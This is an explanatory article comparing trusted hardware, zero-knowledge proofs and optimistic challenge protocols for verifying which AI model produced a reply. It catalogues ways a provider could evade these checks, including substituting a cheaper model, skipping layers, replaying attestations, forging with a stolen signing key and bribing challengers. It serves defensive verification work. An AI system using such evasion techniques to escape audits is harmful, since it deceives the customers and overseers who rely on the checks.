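# Combining trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and optimistic checks to verify AI model outputs

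## What needs checking, and the three kinds of check

Verifiable inference means supplying evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. Most users of large models don't run them themselves. They send a prompt over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns text. They cannot see which model ran, in what form, or with what hidden instructions. Evidence can come from trusted hardware that signs a report, from a cryptographic proof, or from an optimistic check, in which a reply is accepted unless someone shows that it is wrong. Each requires users to trust something different, and many recent designs layer two or three of them.

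### Model substitution

Suppose a small law firm pays for a model with 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights, that determine how a model behaves). The firm sends a client's lease and asks for the earliest date the tenant may leave. The provider runs the request on a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, which needs about a sixth of the arithmetic per word, but bills for the larger one. The reply is fluent and may well be right, and nobody at the firm could tell from reading it which model wrote it.

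The pair of sizes comes from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which calls the practice model substitution. The term covers any cheaper, compressed or altered model served under the name of the promised one. The obvious motive is to save money, though a provider may also reroute requests when the promised model is overloaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists subtler ways to cut costs: storing the weights in fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a long prompt, cutting the model's reasoning budget, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

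There is good evidence that some disreputable resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models without documenting how they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The auditors note that a fingerprint match supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it, and results from three resellers can't show how often the large providers substitute models.

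Statistical tests on the text catch some substitutions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the replies of full-precision models from those of 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model and counts the outliers. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitute in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release from the same model family.

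The auditor in such a test also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out any model whose developer keeps them private. A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) discusses. The result also applies to an endpoint over hundreds of replies, but the law firm wants to check a single reply.

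### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor. If the hardware works as designed, even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, describes the general mechanism, which also applies to the lease.

When the provider starts the enclave, the processor computes a hash of the code it loads, called the measurement. This is a short string that changes if any byte of the code changes. The firm's software then asks for an attestation, a report that contains the measurement and is signed with a key bound to that chip. The chip maker has endorsed the key in a certificate. The firm's software checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that the measurement matches a program that the firm, or someone it trusts, has reviewed. Once both checks pass, the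 software encrypts the lease so that only the enclave can open it. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the reply comes back with a signature over a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply and a one-time number. The number stops the provider from passing off an old report as a new one.

A program's measurement alone does not identify the weights, because the same reviewed program can load the 70-billion-parameter model or the 405-billion one. The program must also hash the weights and include that hash in what the chip signs.

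All this adds little overhead. Russinovich and colleagues give times of 13 and 27 milliseconds for checking two common types of report on a laptop. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced throughput by under 3% at 64 simultaneous requests, though the first word of a reply arrived 9% to 16% later. However, the firm now relies on the chip maker's design, keys and firmware instead of the provider's honesty. It also relies on whoever guards the building, because current server enclaves are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

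### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the provider first publishes a weight commitment *c*, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The firm sends the lease, the provider runs the model and generates a proof, and the firm's software checks the proof. The statement being proved is that there exist weights *W* that match *c* and with which the model turns the prompt *x* (with any random seed the model uses) into the reply *y*.

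Such a system needs three properties. Completeness means that a provider who did the work correctly can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a provider who committed to the large model but ran the small one has only a negligible chance of producing such a proof. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about *W*. This protects the provider but not the user, because the provider still reads the lease.

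The firm can check a computation that it lacks the resources to run. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider multiplies two *n* by *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and claims that their product is *C*. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. To check the result, the firm picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only 3*n*². With *n* at 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If any entry of *C* is wrong, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* will differ for almost every choice of *r*, provided that the entries of *r* come from a large enough range. Modern proof systems extend this kind of random test to whole computations, and the checker never has to handle the matrices.

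Producing a proof takes much more work than checking one. The provider must run the model, rewrite every operation as equations over whole numbers, and commit cryptographically to the record of intermediate values (the trace), so that it cannot change those values after learning where the random test falls. Operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, have no simple equation and need extra techniques. Song puts proving time in the most efficient complete system at roughly 71 to 93 times the time an eight-GPU server needs to read the prompt, counted per GPU. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

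The firm now trusts cryptographic assumptions instead of a chip vendor, but it must also trust the software that turns the model into equations, because a mistake there can let a false statement pass verification. A commitment also doesn't show whose weights it fixes. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that the proof establishes only that some private weights fit the output, so the firm needs separate grounds for believing that *c* belongs to the model it paid for.

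### Optimistic checks

An optimistic check requires proof only if there is a dispute. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) brought the method from blockchains to AI models, along with some blockchain terms. A blockchain is a public log of transactions that many independent computers extend and keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program that those computers run, and it can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A rollup processes transactions in batches away from the blockchain and posts the results there, backed by either a proof or a period for objections. Every computer on a blockchain repeats every computation, so running a language model there is infeasible. Conway and colleagues estimate that even multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would exceed what the Ethereum blockchain allows in one block.

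The provider therefore runs the model on its own machines, posts the reply, and deposits a bond, money it loses if someone shows it cheated. During the challenge window that follows, a challenger, who also puts up a bond, may run the lease through the 405-billion-parameter model and object if the result differs. The smart contract then has to settle the dispute without running the model.

The contract settles the dispute by having the parties narrow it to a single step. Each party's run is a sequence of machine states, from *S*₀ to *Sₙ*. Both accept *S*₀, which contains the model and the lease, but they disagree about *Sₙ*. The challenger commits to a state at the midpoint using a hash, so nobody has to post the whole memory. If the provider accepts that state, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They then repeat this on the half that contains the error. After about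 log₂ *n* rounds, or 30 for a billion steps, one step remains, and the parties agree on the state before it but not the state after. The contract executes that step and penalises whichever party was wrong. To save time, Conway and colleagues first narrow the dispute to one large operation of the network, which both sides can compute at full speed on GPUs, and only then break that operation into elementary steps.

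An optimistic check needs only one honest challenger, even if all the others collude with the provider. But there must be such a challenger, with access to the weights and the prompt and a reason to keep checking when cheating is rare. Two honest runs must also give exactly the same result, which ordinary GPU arithmetic does not guarantee, so opML uses arithmetic that gives the same answer on every machine. The law firm would also have to show its client's lease to strangers to use this kind of check.

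### The trust profiles side by side

A check's trust profile is what must be true for its verdict to be right. The table shows the trust profiles of the three checks, each used alone on the lease request.

| | Enclave | Proof of inference | Optimistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer must trust | The chip maker's design, keys and firmware; the people with physical access; the review of the measured code | The cryptographic assumptions; the software that turns the model into equations; the link between the commitment and the advertised model | At least one honest challenger with the weights, the prompt and time to act; an arbiter that hears every challenge |
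| When the verdict comes | With the reply | When the provider finishes the proof | When the challenge window closes, typically after seven days in blockchain designs |
| What it costs | Special hardware and a few per cent of speed | Many times the computation of the reply itself | A second run of the model for each challenger who checks; money tied up in bonds; waiting |
| Who sees the prompt | The code inside the enclave, not the operator | The provider, and anyone who checks the proof (unless the design hides the prompt) | The provider and every challenger |
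| Who sees the weights | The code inside the enclave, and whoever supplied them | The provider only | The provider and every challenger |
| What failure looks like | A valid signature on a false report | A proof that passes for a false statement, or an honest provider who cannot produce one | Silence: the window closes on a wrong reply |

Some failures in the bottom row are easier to notice than others. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. If the hardware does not detect the flip, an enclave may sign a wrong result, and the report looks like any other. A prover with the same fault produces a proof that does not verify. Proofs lose this advantage when the cause is malice or bad code, because a flaw in the equations can go unnoticed for as long as a stolen signing key.

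### Why designers combine them

None of the three checks in the table meets all of the law firm's needs. The enclave checks the reply quickly enough to be useful and keeps the lease private, but it gives no assurance to a customer who distrusts the chip maker or the data centre. A proof would reassure that customer, but it takes a lot of computation. Optimistic checks take little computation when nobody cheats, but they are slow and don't keep the lease private. An early attempt at a compromise, *opp/ai* (2024), combined proofs with optimistic checks to trade off privacy against computation. Chan and colleagues combine all three methods. The enclave's signature lets the customer rely on the reply at once, challengers may dispute it afterwards, and the provider must prove a random sample of under 1% of replies.

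Their assumption that a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model takes hours is out of date. At the ratio Song reports, each second of prompt reading requires one to two minutes of proving per GPU. A provider that proved every reply would still use most of its computing on proofs, and the firm would have to wait, so a case remains for answering from hardware and auditing later. But the audits can come sooner, and a provider can run more of them than designers assumed in 2025.

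Most of these schemes come from work on blockchains, where a smart contract may pay out based on a model's answer but cannot recompute it. The checks do not require a blockchain. The firm's own computer can verify a signature or a proof, and an escrow agent with a named arbitrator could hold a bond. Outside evaluators have much the same problem as the firm, because a safety test or benchmark run through an API is worth little if the provider used a different model to answer. Challengers are harder to find outside blockchains. If a provider keeps its weights secret, nobody outside can rerun the model, which is why Song rejects re-execution for closed commercial models.

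Chan and colleagues say their combined design requires trust in hardware plus one honest challenger, but "plus" can mean two things. If the enclave is sound, the reply is right even if nobody challenges it. If the enclave is broken, a challenger may still overturn the reply on the sixth day, but by then the firm has told its client when to move out.

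## Stating the claim and the adversary

The claim "The 405-billion-parameter model wrote this reply" is too vague to check. A provider could run the right model in 4-bit form, add a hidden instruction to keep answers short, drop the last ten pages of the lease, and still insist the claim is true. Before choosing verification layers, a designer needs to state the full claim and identify who might want to make it false.

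### The parts of the claim

For the law firm's request, the full claim would be roughly that a model with these weights produced this reply to this request, given this conversation and this hidden system prompt, by running these operations in this number format and picking words by this rule with this seed.

Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers must get the commitment to the weights from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. Even with the right weights, software can load every layer of a model and then skip some, so Song's design also commits to the sequence of operations.

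The number format matters because formats round differently, and a small difference can change the next word, after which the two replies diverge. FlashProve, a prototype prover that Anthropic released in November 2026, works on an integer version of a model, which uses only whole numbers. (Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate design.) Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer version's top choice at every position. An honest provider that serves the floating-point model could not prove those replies under a strict claim. Proof systems also differ in what they prove, so comparing their speeds means little without comparing their claims. *Sable* (2026) presents a prover that fixes every rounding step but does not yet hide the weights, whereas the older system zkLLM hides the weights but approximates some functions.

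The provider puts a hidden system prompt ahead of the user's text. Song's scheme commits to this prompt without revealing it, so the firm can confirm that the prompt matches the commitment but still doesn't know whether it is harmless.

The context is everything else the model reads, including the lease, earlier turns of the conversation and results from tools such as web search. Song links the turns in a chain of hashes, so the provider can't rewrite one without being detected. Tool results are harder to verify because existing proofs cover only the model's own computation. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider who also runs the tools can invent a result and so steer what an AI agent does next.

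A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling rule uses those probabilities to choose one, usually with random numbers generated from a seed. A provider that could pick any seed might generate fifty replies and send the one it preferred, and the claim would still hold. FlashProve-Next ties the randomness to a key that the provider commits to in advance and a fresh number from the server. Song concedes that a provider could still try several server numbers.

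The claim should also cover the whole reply. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although according to Ticong, checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. The claim needs to include a fresh number from the client to tie the reply to this request.

As written, the signed report in Chan and colleagues' scheme has no hash of the weights, so an adversary could substitute different ones. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) includes that hash but omits the one-time number, so an adversary could replay an old report. Neither report lists the hidden prompt or the sampling rule, so the evidence covers them only if the measured program fixes them.

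### Seven realistic cheats

Song's full list of realistic cheats has seven entries. A hash of the loaded weights would reveal only some of them.

| Cheat | Part of the claim it breaks | Would a hash of the loaded weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a smaller, distilled or older model, always or only at busy times | Weights | Yes |
| Storing numbers in fewer bits | Number format | Yes for compressed weights; no for a compressed cache of earlier text |
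| Pruning the model, skipping layers, or using fewer of its expert sub-networks | Operations | Only if the provider alters the weights themselves |
| Dropping earlier turns or part of a long document | Context | No |
| Changing the hidden prompt or cutting the reasoning budget | Hidden system prompt and settings | No |
| Sending draft tokens unchecked | Sampling rule | No |
| Returning a stored reply to the same or a similar request | Link between reply and request | No |

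A common way to speed up a large model is to have a small model guess the next few tokens, called draft tokens. The large model checks them in one pass and keeps only those that its sampling rule allows. A provider that skips this check is sending the small model's text. If the large model checks every token and they all comply, Song treats the reply as legitimate, even if the small model drafted all of it.

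A changed prompt or a stored reply fails Song's checks outright. For the other five cheats, the prover checks random samples of the computation and of the generated tokens, and the verifier accepts the reply unless too much of it is wrong. At the default limit of one half, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that real cheats corrupt far more than this. When a provider routes a request to a cheaper model, practically every block of the computation is wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

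The claim also has to allow for differences between honest providers. Two of them may run the same model with different software and settings, and a test that compares both with a single reference can wrongly flag one as cheating. *API-TAIL* therefore requires its test to flag each honest provider at most 10% of the time. The claim doesn't need to mention intent, because Cai and colleagues count an accidental switch to another model as substitution too.

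Song leaves some cheats out of scope, including one that blanks out the model's internal record of the prompt from an early layer onward. The later layers then have almost nothing to compute but remain consistent with one another. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song excludes it because its only purpose would be to beat these particular checks. That is reasonable if the provider only wants to cut costs, but less so if it is determined to deceive.

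### Who might cheat

Chan and colleagues assume a rational provider, which cheats only if it expects to gain more than it would lose in penalties. Song assumes a fully malicious provider that may retry proofs as often as it likes and collude with other customers. The difference matters most for bonds. A bond larger than the saving on computation deters a provider that wants to save money, but it may not deter a developer that would lose a product launch if its model failed a safety test.

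An outsider who has taken over a server is a different problem, because the provider may be honest and want to catch the intruder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post that gives the example of an attacker who tampers with the token stream. The provider's bond doesn't deter the intruder, since it isn't the intruder's money. Enclaves suit this case well, and a proof also won't verify if the intruder alters the reply. But the intruder can withhold the evidence, so the client's software has to reject replies that arrive without it.

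An attacker with physical access to the machine threatens the enclave itself. Virani models this threat as a small probability of success per attempt. That understates the danger if the attacker extracts a signing key, because one success then lets them sign any number of false reports. The attacker need not be an intruder, since the provider, or the company that rents it space in a data centre, has physical access every day.

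Finally, an attacker may bribe the challengers. Virani calculates that if three challengers are each online 99% of the time, the chance that none responds is one in a million. This is true only if they fail independently, and a bribe can silence all three at once. An attacker who has already broken the enclave has a strong reason to bribe them. Virani accepts that in this case the challengers add no protection beyond the hardware's, and leaves shifting coalitions of bribers and challengers as an open problem.

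### Two arguments that one method is not enough

Chan and colleagues argue that a decentralised system can have only two of three properties: cryptographic certainty that the reply is correct, a final answer in under a second, and checking overhead that is negligible compared with running the model. They call this the verifiability trilemma. In their account, proofs are too slow and add too much overhead, optimistic checks are too slow, and enclaves cannot provide certainty because attackers have broken such hardware before.

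This describes the methods available in 2025 and doesn't prove that no method could do better. Chan and colleagues point out that proving time grows as *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of parameters. But going from 7 billion to 400 billion parameters raises log *N* by only about 18%, so the proving time per parameter hardly changes. Proofs were so slow because of the constant multiplier, which Chan and colleagues put at 1,000 to 10,000, and engineers can reduce it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Proofs still miss both the speed and the cost targets, but by much less than before.

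Under the original definitions of the trilemma's three goals, the combined design doesn't meet all three either, because the reply that arrives within a second carries only a hardware signature.

Virani sets out six requirements: integrity (a wrong reply almost never passes), secrecy of the weights, privacy of the prompt, low latency, low cost, and liveness (every valid request eventually gets a verified reply). Virani then gives a theorem that no single mechanism meets all six for every model size and workload. In the proof, each of the three methods fails at least one requirement, for much the same reasons as in the trilemma, plus the loss of privacy in optimistic checks. This rules out only those three methods, but the theorem covers every possible mechanism. Virani adds that the theorem is "not a simple impossibility result" but an observation about how the methods complement one another.

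The case against proofs rests on an estimate of 14,400 seconds, or four hours, for a 7-billion-parameter model. Virani labels this an extrapolation from a 110-million-parameter model that takes 210 seconds, with time growing as *N*^1.4, but that rule gives about 70,000 seconds. Both figures are now far too high, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 33.6 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens.

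Faster proving can still leave proofs large and slow to check. Virani measures cost by the work of checking a proof on a blockchain, and assumes proofs of about 200 bytes. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and Pogorelec reports a checking time of 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The law firm could accept that, but it is far too much for a smart contract to do directly.

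AZR doesn't meet all six requirements either. In Virani's comparison table, it gets only partial marks for latency and cost. Its full marks for integrity and secrecy of the weights look generous, because AZR sends low-risk requests, 40% of the assumed traffic, to an enclave alone, and enclaves alone get only partial marks for both in the same table. The better argument for combining methods is that different requests have different requirements.

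### What different users need most

The table ranks Virani's six requirements for four kinds of user, with 1 as the most important. The ranking is a judgement, and a particular user might reasonably order the requirements differently.

| Requirement | Outside evaluator | Buyer (the law firm) | Agent that moves money | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy of the weights | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
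| Privacy of the prompt | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Low latency | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Low cost | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Liveness | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

An outside evaluator wants to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. It can wait days for the answer, and it doesn't need many proofs. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about two and a half hours. Since a provider could use the genuine model only for the tests, the evaluator also needs proofs from ordinary public traffic, made against the same commitment. Keeping the weights secret is the second priority, because few developers would take part if they had to expose them.

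The law firm puts privacy first because it owes its client confidentiality. It has no stake in keeping the weights secret.

For an agent that moves money, timing matters nearly as much as integrity. Virani gives the example of an agent managing a $50,000 position. If the agent pays out on a wrong reply, a later challenge may not recover the money. The strong check therefore has to finish before the agent pays, even if that delays the payment.

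A regulator may want to know that a company serves only approved models. Anthropic suggests this as one use for FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Liveness ranks high here because a company breaking the rules would probably produce no proof rather than a false one. The regulator also needs assurance that the company runs no undeclared work, which is missing from Virani's list. A company could prove every reply it declares and still run an unapproved model on other machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses the broader claim that nobody ran undeclared work on a computing cluster, which checks on individual replies can't establish.

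### True and safe answers

Even with perfect evidence for the full claim, the firm knows only that the promised model read the lease and gave this date as the earliest the tenant may leave. The model may still have misread the break clause.

The same gap appears when the check is on a safety measure. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for developers who want to show that their AI agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that screens its inputs and outputs. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in an enclave and then loads the private agent. An attestation ties each reply to the guardrail's code, and anyone can check it in about 5 milliseconds. The check caught every simulated attack, including 10 with altered guardrail code and 100 with altered replies. Running in the enclave increased response times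 by 25% to 38%.

So the user can be confident that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. The content filter in these tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail missed 19% of the false statements. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful replies get through, and the attestation will still be valid. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

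Their setup also brings back the problem of model substitution. The enclave called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, instead of running it locally. The attestation identifies the code that made the call, but it can't show which model answered.

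## Answering from hardware first and auditing afterwards

In a scheme that answers from hardware and audits later, a customer who relies on a reply after checking only the enclave's signature has accepted it provisionally. Final acceptance comes after every required check. Chan and colleagues describe their protocol, Optimistic TEE-Rollups, in enough detail to follow one request through it.

### One request from start to finish

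The law firm's software first encrypts the lease with the enclave's public key, so the provider's staff see only ciphertext. This protects the lease only if the matching private key exists nowhere outside the enclave. Before it sends anything, the firm therefore needs an attestation that includes the public key.

Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the lease, loads the weights and generates the reply. The firm relies on the hardware to isolate the program and on the program to load the promised weights, which the measurement may not cover.

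The hardware then signs a report containing a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply and a one-time number. It can't hash the reply until the reply is complete, so the firm can't verify any text that appears on its screen before then. The signature is good evidence only if the signing key exists nowhere outside the chip and the firm can tell that the number is new.

Next, the provider publishes the reply, the signature and the measurement in a data availability layer, a public store meant to keep data retrievable while people may still need it. A smart contract compares the measurement with a registry of approved programs for each model. Here the firm depends on the store's operators and on whoever reviewed the programs in the registry. The protocol encrypts the prompt but publishes the reply in readable form. A reply such as "The tenant may leave on 1 March" reveals details of a confidential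 lease, so a service for lawyers should publish a hash or ciphertext instead.

The firm's software checks the signature, and the firm provisionally accepts the reply. Chan and colleagues consider this acceptance effectively final for chatbots and other uses that can tolerate a sophisticated attack on the hardware.

After the provider publishes a batch of replies, the contract obtains a number from a verifiable random function, whose output anyone can check. If the number falls below a set threshold, the contract picks one reply from the batch at random, and the provider must supply a proof of inference for it or lose its bond. This works if the proof system is sound and the provider can't predict the draw before publishing. A provider that could predict it would cheat only in batches it knew wouldn't be audited. The audit also needs a deadline. The published algorithm penalises a provider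 whose proof fails but sets no time limit, so a provider could avoid the penalty by never submitting a proof.

The algorithm has two other gaps. The contract draws batches and then checks only one reply in each, so a 1% draw on batches of 100 tests one reply in 10,000. The challenge timer starts only for batches that aren't drawn, so the other 99 replies in a drawn batch get neither a proof nor a challenge window. This is probably an oversight, and a designer can fix it by starting the timer for every batch.

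During the challenge window, a challenger who reruns the model and gets a different reply can post a bond and open a dispute. This works only if the arithmetic is reproducible and an honest challenger can read the prompt. The encryption makes reading the prompt difficult.

The two parties then narrow the dispute by repeated halving, as in opML, but they follow the structure of the model, finding the layer, then the matrix product within that layer, then a single operation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so seven rounds find the layer. Each layer has nine main matrix products, so four more rounds find the product. In most of these products, each number in the result is a sum of 16,384 terms, and 14 more rounds narrow that to one operation. Because the model runs again for every token it generates, the parties must also find the right token, which takes nine rounds for a 500-token reply and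 brings the total to 34. Both parties must stay online throughout, the blockchain must accept their messages in time, and the contract must round numbers exactly as the GPUs did.

The contract executes the disputed operation and takes the loser's bond. A large enough bond may deter cheating, but the protocol has no step that compensates the user. The reply becomes final if nobody disputes it before the window closes or if the provider proves it in a spot-check.

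### The same request with a stolen signing key

Suppose the provider extracts the key its chip uses to sign attestations, runs the 70-billion-parameter model on an ordinary server, and signs a report with that key naming the approved program.

| Step | Does it still protect the firm? |
|---|---|
| Encrypting the prompt | No. The provider can attest to a public key of its own and read the lease. |
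| Running the model in an enclave | No. The model runs outside any enclave. |
| Signing the report | No. The signature is valid, and the measurement and one-time number are the expected ones. |
| Publishing the result | Slightly. The provider can't change its reply afterwards, but the registry check passes. |
| Provisional acceptance | No. The firm relies on the substitute's reply. |
| Random demand for a proof | Yes, if the contract picks this reply. The provider can't prove that the promised model wrote it. |
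| Challenge window | Yes, if an honest challenger has the prompt and reruns it. |
| Narrowing the dispute | Yes. The search doesn't depend on the hardware. |
| Loss of the bond | Only as a deterrent. The firm already has the wrong date. |

Chan and colleagues argue that a thief can forge attestations but not the trace, so a scheme with a broken enclave still works as an ordinary optimistic one. This is true for the correctness of the final result, as long as challengers can do their job. But a customer of an ordinary optimistic scheme knows that the reply is unverified for a week, while the firm here has a valid signature and no reason to wait. The argument also doesn't extend to privacy. If the provider reads the lease, no later proof or challenge can make it secret again, and the audit wouldn't show that the provider had read it.

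A stolen key also makes it harder to assign blame. Chan and colleagues treat the enclave's signature as something the provider can't disown. If the contract relied on that signature alone to identify the provider, an outsider with the key could sign false replies in an honest provider's name and make it lose its bond. Requiring a second signature, with a key that belongs to the provider rather than the chip, prevents this. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimistic scheme in which the provider signs every receipt with its own key.

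### Committing now and recomputing later

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a scheme that needs neither a blockchain nor an enclave that both sides trust. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The scheme is meant for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, to limit how they develop and use AI. The provider here is a country and its companies. An inspector from the other side wants to know what the provider's machines have been running, and the provider wants to keep its weights and its customers' data secret.

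The inspector installs taps on the network links into and out of each group of AI servers. Each tap copies the passing traffic and hashes it in blocks, without identifying which bytes belong to which request. Only the hashes leave the building. The provider recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The provider also keeps the traffic in readable form, or whatever is needed to reproduce it, along with a manifest matching the hashes to requests and replies.

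Days or months later, the inspector picks a random set of hashes. The provider must feed the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three computers from different suppliers, including one that the provider trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and compares the results with the recorded traffic. The room releases a verdict only if the computers agree, and the verdict contains as little information as possible. If the checks pass, it may just repeat the hashes the inspector picked.

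Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. A provider that can't produce data matching a hash fails the audit outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the provider may have lied about the workload or its settings, or something may have broken. They also investigate if the three computers disagree, and in that case no verdict is released. Treating a missing record as a failure closes the loophole in Chan and colleagues' algorithm that let a provider ignore a demand for proof.

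The scheme replaces trust in a chip maker with physical security. Guards, cameras and inspections must ensure that no traffic bypasses the taps and that nobody tampers with the room. Customers get no evidence with their replies, so they have nothing to accept provisionally. A clean audit limits how much of the provider's total activity could have been misreported, which is what an inspector needs to know, but it doesn't verify any particular reply. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise. One open question is how much of the traffic leaving a data centre a rerun can account for.

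Proofs of inference could replace the isolated room, and Cankaya keeps them as a fallback until they mature. Cankaya bases the paper's estimates on zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At FlashProve's reported speed, one GPU would take about 19 seconds to prove a pass of the same length through a 400-billion-parameter model, so speed is less of an obstacle than Cankaya assumes. The harder problem is that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, while the taps record what the floating-point version sent.

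### What to store, and for how long

An audit can only test what someone has kept. The smallest useful record is the text of the request and reply, plus the settings needed to repeat the run, which takes about 5 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens. The FlashProve proof takes about 19 megabytes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a trace that stores just one vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers per layer takes about 4 megabytes per token, or 4.2 gigabytes for the request. A service with a million such requests a day and a seven-day audit window would have to store about 35 gigabytes of text, 130 terabytes of proofs or 30 petabytes of traces.

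It is therefore usually best to store the text and regenerate the trace if an auditor asks. The rerun must match the original, which Cankaya says requires a record of the type of chip, the exact weights in the format served, how the provider divided the model among its chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. Only the last changes from moment to moment, so the extra record for each request is small.

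Some schemes store more data at the time of the reply so that they can postpone the heavy computation. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) tests this on proofs that a customer's bill is correct. The provider stores the inputs to each proof immediately but generates the proof only at the audit. For a request involving eight calls to a model, this cut the delay the protocol added before the reply from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. These proofs cover the charges but not the model's computation, which would take far more work and storage to prove.

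*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to postpone checks on the computation itself. The provider commits to the whole trace, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and later reveals only the parts that an auditor picks at random. The evidence is about 3.4 megabytes. By comparison, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on substitute models leaving visibly different traces instead of on cryptographic soundness. Revealing parts of the trace is quick only while the trace is still in the GPU's memory.

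Song generates proofs in the background after the reply has gone out, and so has to plan for crashes. The provider saves the trace on several machines before it sends the signal that ends the reply. If each proof attempt fails one time in 32 and failures are independent, four attempts will all fail for about one reply in a million. Song treats the failure rate and the independence of failures as engineering assumptions that still need testing. The provider releases each proof at a fixed deadline, even if it is ready early, because the time a proof takes could reveal something about the hidden computation.

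Chan and colleagues do not specify who keeps the prompt. The provider's staff can't read it, yet the provider may have to prove the reply days later. The enclave must therefore store the prompt, or the key that decrypts it, in a form that survives a restart. Otherwise an honest provider could lose its bond because a server rebooted. The firm should also keep a copy, which it can match to the signed hash to show later exactly what it asked.

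In EigenAI, the provider encrypts the prompt and reply and publishes both. If there is a dispute, enclaves that pass attestation can assemble the decryption key from shares held by several parties. This guards against a provider that deletes the evidence. But the same key decrypts every published record, so an attacker who could forge attestations might obtain enough shares to read them all. Published records are hard to withdraw, so the prompts would remain exposed.

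| Design | What the provider keeps | What others hold | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The prompt and whatever it needs to prove or defend the reply | The public store has the reply, signature and measurement | At least until the challenge window closes |
| Alves and colleagues | The means to repeat the run | The public store has the encrypted prompt and reply, and a signed receipt | At least until the challenge window closes; the store is meant to be durable |
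| Cankaya | The traffic or the means to reproduce it, the manifest and the run settings | The inspector has only hashes | As long as the inspector may ask |
| Song | The trace | The customer has the request, reply and proof | The trace until the proof is complete; the proof as long as the customer wants |

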